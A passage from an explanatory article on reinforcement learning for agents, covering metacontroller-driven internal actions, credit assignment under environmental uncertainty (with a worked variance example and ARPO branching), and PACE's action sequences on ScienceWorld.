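Switching on a matrix made the network move towards the matching destination. Switching the matrices on in the right order usually let it complete journeys that were longer than those in its training data and visited destinations in new orders. This is good evidence that the network had learned reusable actions that last for many steps.

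At that stage, the researchers supplied the destination labels and their order. They then trained a second network, a metacontroller, to generate such matrices and decide when to change them without labels. Their method, which they call internal reinforcement learning, rewards choices of internal controller instead of individual movements. It solved tasks that give a single reward at the end, where ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and the team reports that it learned many orders of magnitude faster.

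This is the most direct test here of whether larger actions help, because the learner actually chooses less often. However, it does not separate two benefits. The learner has fewer choices to credit, and it is more likely to find a first success because a random choice now takes it all the way to a destination. The team reports both higher initial success and more efficient credit assignment. Starting ordinary reinforcement learning at the same success rate would help separate the two effects.

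The result may not carry over to language. Every task in these experiments was a sequence of destinations, so suitable large actions existed by design. In a mathematical proof, it's much less clear where one action ends and the next begins.

### When the environment is uncertain

An agent's chance of success depends on search results and websites as well as on its own choices, which makes credit harder to assign.

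Suppose an agent sends a search query that returns a useful page half the time. The agent's chance of success is 0.8 with the page and 0.2 without it, so its chance before the result arrives is 0.5. If the trainer measures value only after the result, the same query gets an advantage of +0.3 on one run and −0.3 on another. These errors average out over many runs, but they account for 0.09 of the final reward's total variance of 0.25. The trainer could reduce this noise by sending the query several times and averaging, which is easy in a simulation but may be impractical or impossible on a live website.

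Branching after the result, as ARPO does, avoids this noise when comparing the agent's next steps, because all the branches start from the same page. But it doesn't show whether the query was good. To learn that, the trainer has to branch before the query and let the environment respond again.

Uncertainty about the environment also limits how long an action can usefully be. An agent looking for a mug can't plan its route to the sink until it has found the mug, however confident it is about opening the first cupboard. If it commits to a longer fixed sequence, it can't respond to observations that could change what it should do next. The task and environment therefore set a minimum number of decisions, however certain the model becomes of its actions.

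An agent may need only a few well-timed observations. On the medium-length ScienceWorld tasks, PACE carried out all eight actions in 83 per cent of its rounds, yet its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than when it always carried out eight. The shorter sequences in the remaining rounds seem to account for most of that difference, although Li, Yang and colleagues couldn't identify which ones mattered.
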